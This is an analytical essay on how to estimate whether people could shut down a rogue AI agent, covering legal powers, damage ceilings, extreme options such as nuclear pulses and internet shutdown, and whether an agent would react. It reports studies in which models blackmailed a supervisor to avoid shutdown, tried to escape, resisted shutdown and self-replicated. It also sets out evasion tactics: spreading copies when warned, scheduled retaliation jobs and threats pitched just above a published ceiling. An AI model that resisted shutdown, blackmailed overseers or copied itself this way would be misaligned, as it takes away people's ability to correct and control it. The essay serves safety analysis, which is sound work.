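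Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have also drafted a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models. Blocking a model is easiest before its release, because once copies are running, officials still have to find someone who can stop them. The draft would also override state AI laws. If it removed a state's power to order a shutdown without creating an equally quick federal power, it could lower q.

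CSET was still describing kill-switch requirements as proposals on 12 November, when the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) was 112 days old. An ordinary bill is therefore too slow for an attempt that must succeed within a week. Congress could act much faster in a crisis, as it did in 1933, but Roosevelt's law dealt with banks that were already closed and mostly needed permission to reopen. In a day, Congress could authorise officials to enter a data centre, but it could not give them a register of chips, a tested way of stopping a model, or staff who know how to use either.

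Under Lieu's bill, the Secretary could use the emergency power without waiting for new regulations, but the department would have up to 90 days to write the rules requiring companies to maintain a way to shut their systems down. During that time, a lawful order might reach a company that has no good way to obey it.

On this reading, q must allow for the chance that the new power arrives too late, just as it must for an off switch that a coalition has yet to build.

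### Acting without legal authority

On the loosest reading, officials needn't wait for a legislature. This reading is harder to apply than it looks, because what officials "would do" depends on their courage, their politics and their respect for the courts. These traits partly determine whether officials would make the attempt, which belongs under r. It is cleaner to assume the actor is willing to break the law and then ask how everyone else would respond.

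Dropping the requirement of lawfulness gives the actor more plans to choose from, but other people may still refuse orders that are or might be unlawful. Suppose a shutdown needs a utility to cut the power, a fuel company to stop its deliveries, and a landlord to open the building. If each has a 0.95 chance of obeying a lawful order in time, and their decisions are independent, all three obey with probability 0.86. If each has only a 0.7 chance of obeying an order of doubtful legality, that probability falls to 0.34. The actor could send soldiers instead, but they too may ask whether the order is lawful.

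A court may also reverse an unlawful shutdown. In April 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to avert a strike. In June the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so, and the government returned the mills. A firm that makes money from an AI system would have strong reason to sue, as the steel companies did. If success means that no copy restarts for a year without the actor's permission, the attempt fails if a court orders the power back on after eight weeks.

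Eight weeks would sometimes be enough. Investigators might use the time to find the hidden copies or to persuade the court that the danger was real. If a system were killing people in large numbers, few judges would be likely to order anyone to restart it. The loosest reading is most convincing in those cases, when the danger is so obvious that nearly everyone would help. Brown's rented agent is a harder case for that reading, because its operator's logs show nothing wrong.

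This reading also relies on the cost ceiling to rule out desperate measures, such as disabling electronics with a nuclear pulse or shutting down the global internet.

### When a court ruling changes the answer

Under the strictest reading, q can oddly depend on what a statute covers. Suppose an agent is running in one known data centre, whose operator refuses to unplug it. The government relies on an old emergency statute that may not cover data centres. If it does, officials can enter the building and q is 0.9. If it doesn't, they must sue the operator, the agent will probably escape first, and q is 0.2.

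While the two outcomes are equally likely, q is 0.55. On Monday a court rules that the statute covers data centres, and q rises to 0.9. On Thursday an appeals court reverses the ruling, and q falls to 0.2. At θ = 0.5, the agent is recoverable on Monday and irrecoverable on Thursday, although nobody has changed the agent, its weights or the machines it runs on.

Control is relative to the people who hold it, so it can change when their situation changes and the machine stays the same. The strict reading therefore isn't wrong just because it implies that a judge could make a machine unstoppable by signing an order. If the data centre's landlord changed the locks, q might also fall without any change in the agent, and that wouldn't be mysterious.

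A regulator also needs to know about the ruling, because it means that officials who could have acted on Monday can't lawfully act on Thursday, and that the remedy is a new statute. A measure that ignored the ruling would hide this until someone tried to use the power. But a government would be making a serious mistake if it gave up on shutting down the agent because the agent was called "irrecoverable", when a one-page law would have solved the problem.

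Reporting q for all three readings avoids this. These figures are invented, and they assume that the agent in the known data centre stays where it is:

| Invented case | Existing powers | Powers a legislature could grant in time | Anything officials would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in one known data centre, three days allowed | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| The same agent, one year allowed | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
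| Agent on unknown machines in many countries, one year allowed | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Passing a law before the emergency would help a great deal in the first case, because most of the problem there is legal. Hardly any of the problem is legal in the third case, so a kill-switch law alone would achieve almost nothing.

If a regulator needs only one estimate of the chance that a shutdown attempt would succeed, the estimate should assume existing legal powers when it is used for early precautions, such as refusing to let an agent run in a building that officials can't enter quickly. Before anyone gives up on shutting a system down, the chance should also be low when unlawful attempts are counted.

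In the United States, officials may have trouble finding out which powers they already have. Federal courts rule only on actual disputes, so the first ruling on whether an old emergency statute covers a data centre might come during the emergency. Congress could settle the question beforehand by amending the statute.

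## How much damage may the attempt do?

AI systems need electricity and working chips, so people might be able to stop any of them by destroying enough power stations, cables and data centres. Without a limit on the damage allowed, a definition would count a system as recoverable even if people could stop it only by ruining the country around it.

A very low ceiling on damage would exclude shutdowns that operators could carry out. Switching off a large country's mobile phone networks for a day would cost far more than $1 million, so under a $1 million ceiling those networks would count as impossible to shut down, even though their engineers could do it within hours. The same would apply to most railways, banks and power grids.

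The official definitions set no ceiling, so anyone choosing one has to estimate what more damage would buy.

### Three extreme options

It is doubtful that enough destruction would stop every AI system. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer 2025), a RAND paper, examines three measures that the United States might take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. It assumes that a rogue system has spread around the world, or is about to, and that catastrophe is imminent. Vermeer told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

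One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion produces a fast electromagnetic pulse, which creates high voltages in wires and can burn out the electronics attached to them. At its strongest, the pulse could put about 500 volts across an antenna one centimetre long.

The pulse is close to full strength only over an area of roughly 100,000 square kilometres, about the size of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the Earth's land about 150. There would have to be pauses between them, of unknown length, while the atmosphere recovered. (These are rough figures, which he worked out from a chart in a 2010 study.)

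Even at full strength, the pulse might leave many of the chips intact. A metal-clad building without windows weakens it tenfold, and large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. Power lines are more exposed, so the attack could still wreck a country's grid. Losing the grid might hurt the AI system, but it would also hurt the people trying to fight it.

Vermeer concludes that the pulse would be a viable option only if four things were true:

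- It would damage enough of the electronics that the system needs.
- The United States would have enough suitable weapons and ways to deliver them.
- The damage would hurt the AI system more than it hurt humanity's ability to respond.
- Other nuclear powers would not mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

He thinks it extremely unlikely that all four would hold, especially for a worldwide attack. If people know where the system is running, cutting the power there would probably be better.

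Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies of the AI to spread and coordinate. The United States could try to do this through the routing system, which networks use to share which addresses they can reach. If all the largest backbone providers withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of those providers are probably outside the United States, and monitoring systems might reverse the changes automatically.

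The system that translates website names into numerical addresses is an easier target. Twelve organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States, run its 13 root servers. If all the root servers went down, most lookups would probably fail after a day, once stored copies of the records had expired. But a capable AI system could keep its own list of numerical addresses and carry on.

Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still. It has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to each other, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites, domestic links and private networks would still work.

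Any of these methods could cause severe harm, because finance, public safety, traffic control, armed forces and industrial control systems all use the internet. None of the methods would stop any copy of the system from running, so an internet shutdown alone would fail the success condition. It could only slow the system down while people searched for the copies, and they would have to organise the search without the internet.

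The remaining option is to use other AI systems. Vermeer discusses "digital vermin", programs that would spread to the same machines as the rogue system and use up their processing power, and "hunter/killer AI", which would find the copies and delete them. Both are still speculative, and he gives no estimate of how many machines either could reach.

These tools would probably do less damage than a nuclear pulse or an internet shutdown if they worked as intended. But digital vermin would also take processing power from the machines' owners, and a built-in off switch might give the rogue system a way to defeat them. A hunter might need as much independence as its target to win, in which case people might lose control of the hunter too. Its main advantage is that its makers could run it on whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to steal computing power.

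Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other two options, but he expects none of the three to be reliable, even if the authorities accept severe damage. For a system that has spread widely enough, q may therefore stay low no matter how high the ceiling is. His study is preliminary and leaves out measures that several countries could prepare together. He thinks such preparation could allow fast local and national responses that do less damage than one country acting alone against the whole world.

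### When people depend on the system

Shutting a system down can become more damaging without any change to the system or its defences. The US military's attempt to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, is a mild example. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered the federal government to stop using the company's products. According to Fortune (2026), Claude had until recently been the only AI model authorised for classified settings. The Pentagon got six months to phase it out and kept using it in the war with Iran.

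Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. In Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said that just starting the transition in the Iran operations would take more than a month. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that some military users were delaying the change and that recertifying systems could take months.

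Claude did nothing to prevent any of this. The Pentagon could presumably have stopped using it much sooner if it had been willing to disrupt a war. It accepted a six-month delay to avoid that disruption, but it might have accepted far more disruption if it had thought Claude was about to kill people. The episode is therefore evidence of how disruptive stopping would have been, but provides little evidence about whether the Pentagon was able to stop.

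Such cases may become more common because, according to RAND, governments are rapidly bringing AI into everything from administration to national defence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an organisation can keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, but find it increasingly hard to intervene because there is no workable alternative to the system.

The paper also distinguishes between a failure that spreads from one service to the next and a weakness that makes many services fail together. Shutting down a widely used model could cause both kinds of failure. A hospital, a bank and a grid operator that all relied on it would lose it at the same time, and the grid operator's failure might then cut off the hospital's electricity.

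Preparation can greatly reduce the damage a shutdown attempt does. Suppose an agent manages beds and staff for 200 hospitals from one data centre, and cutting the power there has a 0.9 chance of stopping it for good. Each hospital loses $5 million a day until it can manage without the agent. The attempt costs $30 billion if that takes 30 days, but $2 billion if the hospitals have practised working without the agent and need only two days.

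With a ceiling of $10 billion, the power cut is a permitted plan only for the hospitals that have practised. If no cheaper plan works, the other hospitals have lost the ability to shut the agent down, even though the agent is as easy to unplug as it was before any hospital used it.

The fallback must also be independent of the system. If the hospitals' backup is another copy of the same agent, a successful shutdown will stop the backup too. Staff who can assign beds without software may be more useful than a second data centre.

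Gruetzemacher recommends similar preparation for whole countries, giving priority to food, medicines and electricity. If leaders know that a country can survive a drastic shutdown, he argues, they are more likely to order one when it is necessary. This would raise r, the chance that anyone makes the attempt. It would also reduce the damage from each plan, so more plans would fit under the same ceiling. Gruetzemacher thinks food is probably the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe. However, he says no state has acted on their findings.

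A system might also deliberately make a shutdown more damaging, for example by threatening to retaliate, but shutting down a system that people depend on can do a lot of damage even if the system never reacts.

### How the chance of success rises with cost

We can estimate q for several damage ceilings instead of picking one first. Let q(C) be the success probability of the best plan that does no more than C in damage. Raising the ceiling can't lower q, just as loosening the legal limits can't.

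The table gives invented figures for one system, with the other parts of the definition held fixed:

| Most damage allowed | Cost | q |
|---|---|---|
| Local outages | $1 billion | 0.10 |
| A national outage | $100 billion | 0.60 |
| Lasting global damage | $20 trillion | 0.85 |

Instead of a yes or no, an assessor can report the lowest cost at which q reaches the threshold:

C*(θ) = min {C : q(C) ≥ θ}

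If we consider only these three levels, C* is $100 billion at θ = 0.5 and $20 trillion at θ = 0.8. At θ = 0.9 no level qualifies, because even lasting global damage doesn't give a high enough chance.

This figure is more informative than a verdict. Under a ceiling of $1 billion, a system that people could stop for $2 billion and one that nobody could stop at any price are both irrecoverable, but they call for very different responses. C* can also give early warning. If it rises from $1 million to $900 million in a year, the verdict under the $1 billion ceiling is still "recoverable", but it will probably change soon.

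The real curve may jump suddenly. Gruetzemacher divides responses into three classes. Class 0 disrupts at most a single data centre. Class 1 restricts important infrastructure, for example by shutting down computing clusters or parts of a network. Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure, such as power, on a wide scale and could affect billions of people. He expects that people will rarely need to shut down just two or three data centres, because a system that has escaped from one has probably spread to many. The damage done by stopping it could then go from trivial to enormous within a few days.

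Whether people should make the attempt depends on both C* and how much harm the system would otherwise do. Suppose success would prevent all the remaining harm and failure would prevent none. In the table, accepting a national outage instead of local ones costs an extra $99 billion and raises q by 0.5, which is worthwhile if the remaining harm is more than $198 billion. Accepting lasting global damage instead of a national outage costs another $19.9 trillion and raises q by only 0.25, so the remaining harm would have to exceed about $80 trillion.

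Gruetzemacher suggests a simpler rule, in which a class of response becomes justified once the damage from the incident is of the same order of magnitude as the damage the response would do. This works fairly well for measures that would probably succeed, but it is too permissive for measures that are unlikely to work. If a measure raises q by only 0.01, the harm it could prevent must be 100 times the harm it would do, and Vermeer's analysis suggests that some of the most destructive measures may be unlikely to work. The rule should also count only harm still to come, since shutting the system down can't undo harm already done.

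Costs are also uncertain. Suppose a plan has a 95% chance of costing $1 billion and a 5% chance of starting a conflict that costs $1 trillion. Its most likely cost is $1 billion, but its average cost is about $51 billion. A $10 billion ceiling would allow the plan if it applied to the most likely cost, but not if it applied to the average. The average is the safer choice, but it can still hide a small chance of something unacceptable, such as nuclear war, so it may be best to limit that chance separately.

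### Does a ceiling bring in values?

Someone might object that a technical definition shouldn't depend on a political judgment about how bad a blackout is. Two engineers could agree on where every copy of the system is and how likely each shutdown plan is to work, but disagree about whether the loss of control is irrecoverable because one would accept a national outage and the other wouldn't.

This is partly right. Even measuring the damage involves value judgments, because it may include deaths, lost income and harm to people abroad. Converting these to dollars, as the table does, means deciding what a death is worth before anyone has discussed the ceiling.

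But leaving out the ceiling is also a choice, because it treats a plan that would kill millions of people as just as good as pulling a plug if both are equally likely to work. Few people would accept that if someone stated it openly. The omission can also mislead people, who will probably assume that stopping a "recoverable" system wouldn't destroy their country.

Car insurers deal with a similar problem. A mechanic can rebuild almost any damaged car given enough money, but an insurer writes the car off when the repair would cost too much relative to its value. Although that limit, unlike the mechanic's estimate, is not a technical matter, "written off" is still a useful term. It would be less useful if insurers kept the limit secret.

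An assessment of an AI system can separate estimating q from choosing the ceiling in the same way. Engineers and emergency planners can estimate q for a range of damage levels, listing deaths, financial losses and damage abroad separately. Someone else can then choose the ceiling, and anyone who disagrees can look up the result for a different one.

### Who should set it?

The developer is a poor choice because it has reasons to want different ceilings at different times. Before releasing a product, it would benefit from a high ceiling, which makes the product look easy to stop. Once the product is earning money, a low ceiling would protect the company from an expensive shutdown.

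An elected government has the best claim to decide how much damage the attempt may do within its own country, preferably before any emergency. Other officials could have authority to approve smaller amounts of damage. Gruetzemacher proposes a similar arrangement for hostile systems, in which each more damaging step needs approval from a higher level. Class 2 measures would need approval from the highest political authority and extremely strong evidence that the threat was real.

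Damage abroad is harder to deal with, because a government that used a nuclear pulse or shut down the global internet could cripple hospitals in countries that had no say in the decision. Allies could agree in advance how much disruption each would tolerate for the sake of the others. Without an agreement, a national assessment should probably leave out plans that do most of their damage abroad, and report separately how much they would add to q.

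It's better to keep the ceilings fixed and let the danger determine how much damage people should actually be willing to do. People would accept more damage to stop a system that threatened millions of lives than to stop one that was stealing money. But if the ceiling rose with the danger, an agent that people could stop only with a national blackout would be irrecoverable while it was emptying bank accounts, and would become recoverable when it started killing people.

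## What if the AI system reacts to the attempt?

An agent that reads email and monitors its own servers might notice a shutdown attempt and respond before people finish, a possibility that most of the examples so far leave out. Even preparing for an attempt could trigger a response. Suppose a company starts listing every server that an agent uses, and the agent can read the company's internal messages. By the time the list is complete, the agent may have copied itself to machines that aren't on it.

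### Finks and masks

Philosophers have a similar problem with dispositions, such as fragility. On the simplest account, which resembles the conditional analysis of ability, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. C. B. Martin published a counterexample to this kind of account in 1994, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes. A dead electrical wire is connected to a device that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live at that moment. If "live" means "would conduct electricity if touched", the wire counts as live, even though it is dead whenever nothing is touching it.

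Martin called the device an electro-fink, and a "fink" is now anything that adds or removes a disposition when someone tests for it. The device can also run in reverse, so that a live wire goes dead when touched. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis 1997) points out that a fast circuit breaker does much the same thing.

An AI system could behave like Martin's wire. Suppose an agent runs on one server and has made no copies of itself, but it monitors for signs of a shutdown and would send its weights to a hundred rented machines if it detected any. An inspector today would find one process on one machine, which anyone could unplug. But if someone started trying to unplug it, the agent would send out its weights, and they would soon have a hundred more machines to find.

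A "mask" blocks a disposition's effect without changing the disposition. A fragile glass in thick packing wouldn't break if someone dropped the box, but it is still just as fragile. Similarly, an agent with no defences of its own might be hard to stop because its owner restarts it from a backup after every shutdown, or because foreign soldiers guard the building. Lewis gives the example of Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to mess with only because he has a very big brother.

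People need to act faster or more quietly to overcome a fink, but to overcome a mask they have to deal with whatever is protecting the system. A quicker way of cutting the power won't help if the owner will switch the power back on.

Masks can also apply to people's abilities. Vetter explains in *Are Abilities Dispositions?* that some philosophers treat the gust of wind that spoils a good golfer's shot as a mask. On this view, the golfer still has the ability to make the shot, but something external interferes.

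Lewis tries to save a version of the conditional account. Roughly, he asks whether the glass would break if someone struck it and it kept, for long enough, the property that makes it fragile. The equivalent question for the agent is whether people could shut it down if it stayed as easy to stop as it is now. They could, but the agent wouldn't stay that easy to stop, so the answer doesn't help anyone who has to make the attempt.

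Other philosophers defend the simple account. Choi and Gundersen argue that the packed glass isn't disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. Hájek also denies that cases like Martin's refute the simple account, although his own *Minkish dispositions* offers different counterexamples. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* objects that nobody can easily list everything that must be absent, and that a catch-all such as "nothing prevents it from breaking" makes the definition circular.

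A shutdown definition that assumed no interference would have the same problem. Every agent would stop if nothing prevented it from stopping, so a company could truthfully say this about any agent. It's better to include the interference and estimate how much it lowers q.

### Surprised or warned

"People could stop it" can mean that they could stop the system if they took it by surprise, or that they could stop it even if it had been warned. The agent on one server is recoverable under the first definition but may be irrecoverable under the second.

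The definitions can also give different dates for the loss. The agent in the earlier example began copying itself on 1 March, and by 10 March it had spread too widely to stop. Suppose that from 15 February it could have spread just as widely within an hour of noticing an attempt to shut it down. The warned definition then dates the loss to 15 February, when there was only one copy and the agent had done nothing unusual.

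Lewis discusses a possible objection to the simple account, in which a glass would "somehow see" a blow coming and lose its fragility beforehand. A defender of the account could reply that we should imagine the blow while keeping everything before it as it actually was. Nothing would then give the blow away, so the glass would still be fragile and would break.

That is a poor way to think about shutdowns, though it may be a fair way to think about glasses, because it assumes the power goes off with no meeting, phone call or warrant beforehand, and few actors could arrange that. Timing has to start with the first preparation. The formula for q already allows for this, because a plan covers everything the actor does from now on, including anything that might alert the system.

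Some actors can surprise a system much more easily than others. A developer can cut the power to its own servers without telling anyone outside a small team. A government that needs a new law has to debate it in public, where any agent that browses the web could read the bill. The surprise figure is therefore more realistic for a developer acting alone, and the warned figure is more realistic for a legislature or a large coalition. The rule that a group never does worse than one of its members can also fail if discussion among the members alerts the system before anyone acts.

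### A game of move and reply

A warned attempt is like a game in which people move, the system replies to whatever it has noticed, people move again, and so on until time runs out. The two success probabilities are:

q(surprise) = max P(S | do(plan), no reply), over all plans

q(warned) = max min P(S | do(plan), replies), with the max over plans and the min over the system's possible replies

In words, the warned figure assumes that the system answers each plan in the most damaging way it can, and then picks the plan that does best on that assumption. These figures are invented:

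| People's plan | No reply | Agent copies itself to new machines | Agent leaves dormant copies that restart later | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the power at the known site today | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Trace every copy for a week, then cut the power everywhere at once | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Against an agent that doesn't react, the week of tracing is the better plan, and q is 0.95. Against a warned agent, cutting the power today is better, and q is only 0.50. At θ = 0.9, the agent is therefore recoverable only if it isn't warned. Tracing does so badly against a warned agent because the agent might notice and respond to each request to a cloud provider.

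People could try to trace the copies in secret. If there is a 20% chance that the agent finds out and starts copying itself, the chance of success is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.78. That is slightly below the 0.80 chance from cutting the power today, before the agent notices anything. Searching first is better only if the chance of discovery is below about 18%.

Assuming the worst case is often too pessimistic. A real system may not notice the attempt, may react ineffectively, or may do as people ask. An obedient system could help by listing its copies and stopping them, in which case warning it would raise the chance of success. An assessor who can estimate how likely each reaction is should use those estimates instead of the worst case, and report the worst-case figure alongside them.

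### Threats of retaliation

A system might also respond with a threat. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails implying that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the system down at 5 pm. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The supervisor could still have gone ahead, but would have risked having the affair exposed.

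A large enough threat can push a plan over the cost ceiling. Suppose unplugging an agent would do $2 billion in damage, and the agent threatens to wipe a bank's records, which would add $40 billion. If the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding, the average cost of the plan rises to $22 billion. Under a $10 billion ceiling, the plan is no longer allowed, even though the plug is as easy to pull as before.

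The threat is much weaker if the agent has to be running to carry it out. An agent that hasn't yet sent a blackmail email can't send it after a successful shutdown, so a fast attempt might avoid the damage. A scheduled job that wipes the records unless the agent cancels it each day is worse, because it would still run after the agent stopped. People would need to find and disable the job first, and looking for it might alert the agent.

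A published ceiling creates a further problem. An agent, or a criminal using one, that knew the ceiling was $10 billion would only have to threaten slightly more than that. One solution is to report q with and without the threatened damage. If the two figures are far apart, backing up the bank's records would probably help more than finding a better way to cut the power. (A threat that merely frightens people out of trying lowers r, as with the payment-network ministers.)

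### Can current systems copy themselves?

The most dangerous reply in the table depends on the AI system's ability to replicate itself, which researchers have tested in parts. RepliBench, a benchmark built by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), has separate tasks for obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, running them on new machines, and staying there. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for five leading models from the third quarter of 2025. They were best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access to them. AISI warns that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could replicate in practice or would try to.

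Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested the whole process. The researchers, from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, told models to break into a deliberately weak test server and set up a working copy of a model there. In runs where the model didn't refuse, the success rates were:

| Developer | 2025 model | Success | 2026 model | Success |
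|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 6% | Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 0% | GPT-5.4 | 33% |

Refusals greatly affect some of these figures. GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs, so it succeeded in only about 15% overall. The Claude and GPT models couldn't copy their own weights, which their developers keep private, so they copied an open-weight Qwen model from Alibaba. A small Qwen model copied itself in 33% of the runs where it didn't refuse. In a separate demonstration, it spread from one machine to three others across three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after a single instruction.

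Making each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. If every copy made one attempt an hour and a third of the attempts succeeded, one copy would grow to about 18 in ten hours, on average. People would have to remove more than a quarter of the copies every hour to make the number fall. But in one series of tests with a larger Qwen model, the success rate at the third step of a chain was 6%. At that rate, one copy would grow to fewer than two in ten hours, on average.

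These calculations also assume that another suitable server is always available to attack. The test servers each had one easy weakness and no other defences, and the instructions told the model where to find them. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that are reachable, badly protected and equipped with the right chips. Such servers are still a small share of those on the internet.

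The newest results, which Anthropic released in October, support the same conclusion. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole self-replication process in simplified tests with some security steps removed. Fairly small models, with fewer than 30 billion parameters, struggled to finish it. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks small models may be only months from being able to copy themselves on small devices, and that such a replicator "would be challenging to shut down".

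That seems right, since copies in people's homes would be much harder to find than copies in data centres.

Uuk and colleagues were more doubtful after reviewing 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they found conflicted. The 2026 results, from newer models, leave little doubt that some models can copy a model onto weakly protected machines when told to. They provide much less evidence about whether a model would do so without being told. Air and colleagues note that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations.

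### Do they resist being shut down?

*Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2024) describes a test in which OpenAI's o1 tried to escape when it appeared to face shutdown. It did so in a small percentage of cases where the testers had strongly pressed it to achieve its goal at all costs.

Palisade's later shutdown tests used a more ordinary task. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that the researchers gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

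Telling the models to comply with shutdown requests reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

Critics think the models were mostly confused about which instruction mattered more. Two Google DeepMind researchers found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions also explained how to let the shutdown happen. Resistance stayed at zero even when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them, which is hard to explain if the models were trying to survive. Thorstad adds that Palisade studied a single task, that nothing harmful depended on it, and that most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4.

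The critics are probably right that these tests provide little evidence of a wish to survive. But a shutdown attempt fails if the agent keeps running, even if only to finish its work. If unclear instructions caused the resistance, people should start by clearly telling the system to stop. The low rates of disobedience in Biyani and colleagues' newer tests suggest that this would often work.

But asking warns a system that might not obey. Suppose people ask the agent to stop and cut the power at once if it refuses. Suppose also that the shutdown is certain to succeed if the agent obeys, and that cutting the power after a refusal has a 0.50 chance of success. With the figures in the first table, asking first is then better than cutting the power today without warning only if the agent is more than 60% likely to obey.

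*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a warned system. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory told agents to keep an online service available while an automated process repeatedly removed running copies of it. The lasting solution was to set the service up separately, where the process couldn't reach it. Most of the models added copies at least sometimes, but often where the process kept removing them. In 14 of the 21 model set-ups, the agent never moved the service. Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved it most often, in 70% of runs.

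These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The agents were also following an instruction to keep the service running. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a system that reacts will choose its best reply.

A different AI system might resist the shutdown. Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned this pattern from human writing, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. If this happened during a real attempt, it would be a mask, because the target could be obedient while another system, like Willie's brother, protected it. This would be a particular problem if the protector were the AI assistant that people were using to search for copies.

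### Tests without a determined opponent

None of these experiments shows whether a well-resourced shutdown attempt would fail. In Palisade's shutdown tests, the models were up against a short program, and in the Shanghai tests, an automated process that kept repeating the same action. Nobody seized a server, called a cloud provider or cut off the electricity. A model that gets around a shutdown program 95% of the time may be unable to stop someone with a key to the server room from turning it off.

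In the copying tests, no defender responded once a copy was running. Air and colleagues ended the three-continent demonstration themselves after the third copy, which was still working and could have attacked more machines. Stopping it was easy because they controlled every machine. They also point out that companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, far longer than a model needs to make a copy. That delay is a serious concern for surprise attacks by AI systems, but it applies to companies that don't yet know there is anything to find. A government that was already searching might be much faster.

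The tests also don't show that such an attempt would succeed. But models broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026, so weak laboratory servers aren't the only ones at risk. An AI system that had advance warning might also prepare for longer than any experiment lasts. Uuk and colleagues point out that truly realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible under responsible research practices. For example, nobody can responsibly release a self-copying agent onto the internet to find out whether governments could stop it.

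## Can the chance of success be estimated from parts, tests and drills?

Only a real shutdown attempt is a complete test, but for the systems that worry people most, it would usually be too damaging. It might also change what it was meant to measure, because the agent could react and the people involved would fix whatever had gone wrong. Assessors therefore have to infer q from indirect evidence.

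Engineers in other industries have made such estimates for decades. Refinery engineers, for example, routinely estimate the chance that emergency shutdown equipment will work, even though they hope never to use it.

### A valve that almost never closes

A refinery's emergency shutdown valve can stay open for years while oil or gas flows through it. It may rust in place, or the air line that drives it may leak, and nobody will notice because an open valve looks the same whether or not it can close. Engineers therefore estimate its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when someone needs it to close.

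Let λ be the rate at which the valve develops hidden faults and τ the time between tests. Just after a test, the valve works. The chance that it has since developed a fault grows steadily and reaches about λτ just before the next test, so the average over the whole interval is:

PFD ≈ λτ/2

A valve that develops 0.02 hidden faults a year and is tested once a year has a PFD of 0.01. Monthly tests would reduce this to about 0.0008. The formula assumes that each test finds every fault, that someone then repairs it, and that an emergency is equally likely at any time between tests. The last assumption is usually reasonable for a valve, but much less so for an AI system that might choose when to cause trouble.

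Closing the valve completely stops the plant, which is expensive, so engineers often use a partial-stroke test. They close the valve slightly and reopen it while the oil keeps flowing. This shows that the valve isn't stuck, but not that it would close fully or seal tightly. Suppose partial tests detect 60% of faults and engineers run them monthly, with a full test every four years. The PFD is then 0.0165, compared with 0.04 for the full tests alone. Nearly all of that 0.0165 comes from faults that the partial test can't detect, so running it more often would barely lower the PFD.

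A backup valve on the same pipe can fail from the same cause as the first, such as a defect in the batch they came from or a frozen air line that both depend on. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and it is often the main reason that backups add less protection than expected. If the two valves fail independently and engineers test them together once a year, the chance that neither works is about 1 in 7,500. If a tenth of faults affect both valves at once, the chance rises to about 1 in 900.

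A developer could rate its stop command in the same way. Software changes much more often than a valve does, and an engineer updating one program can break another without noticing. If such updates disabled the stop command twice a year on average, monthly tests would give a PFD of about 8% and weekly tests about 2%. Stopping one test agent takes almost no resources, so weekly tests seem feasible. They would be partial-stroke tests, though, because stopping one agent doesn't show that the same command would stop a hundred thousand at once.

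### Certifying weapons without exploding them

The United States carried out its last explosive nuclear test in 1992, but for decades afterwards the directors of its weapons laboratories reported every year on whether the stockpile would work. Their staff took sample weapons apart to look for ageing, tested the components, and ran experiments with plutonium that stopped short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. They also checked computer models against records of more than a thousand earlier explosions.

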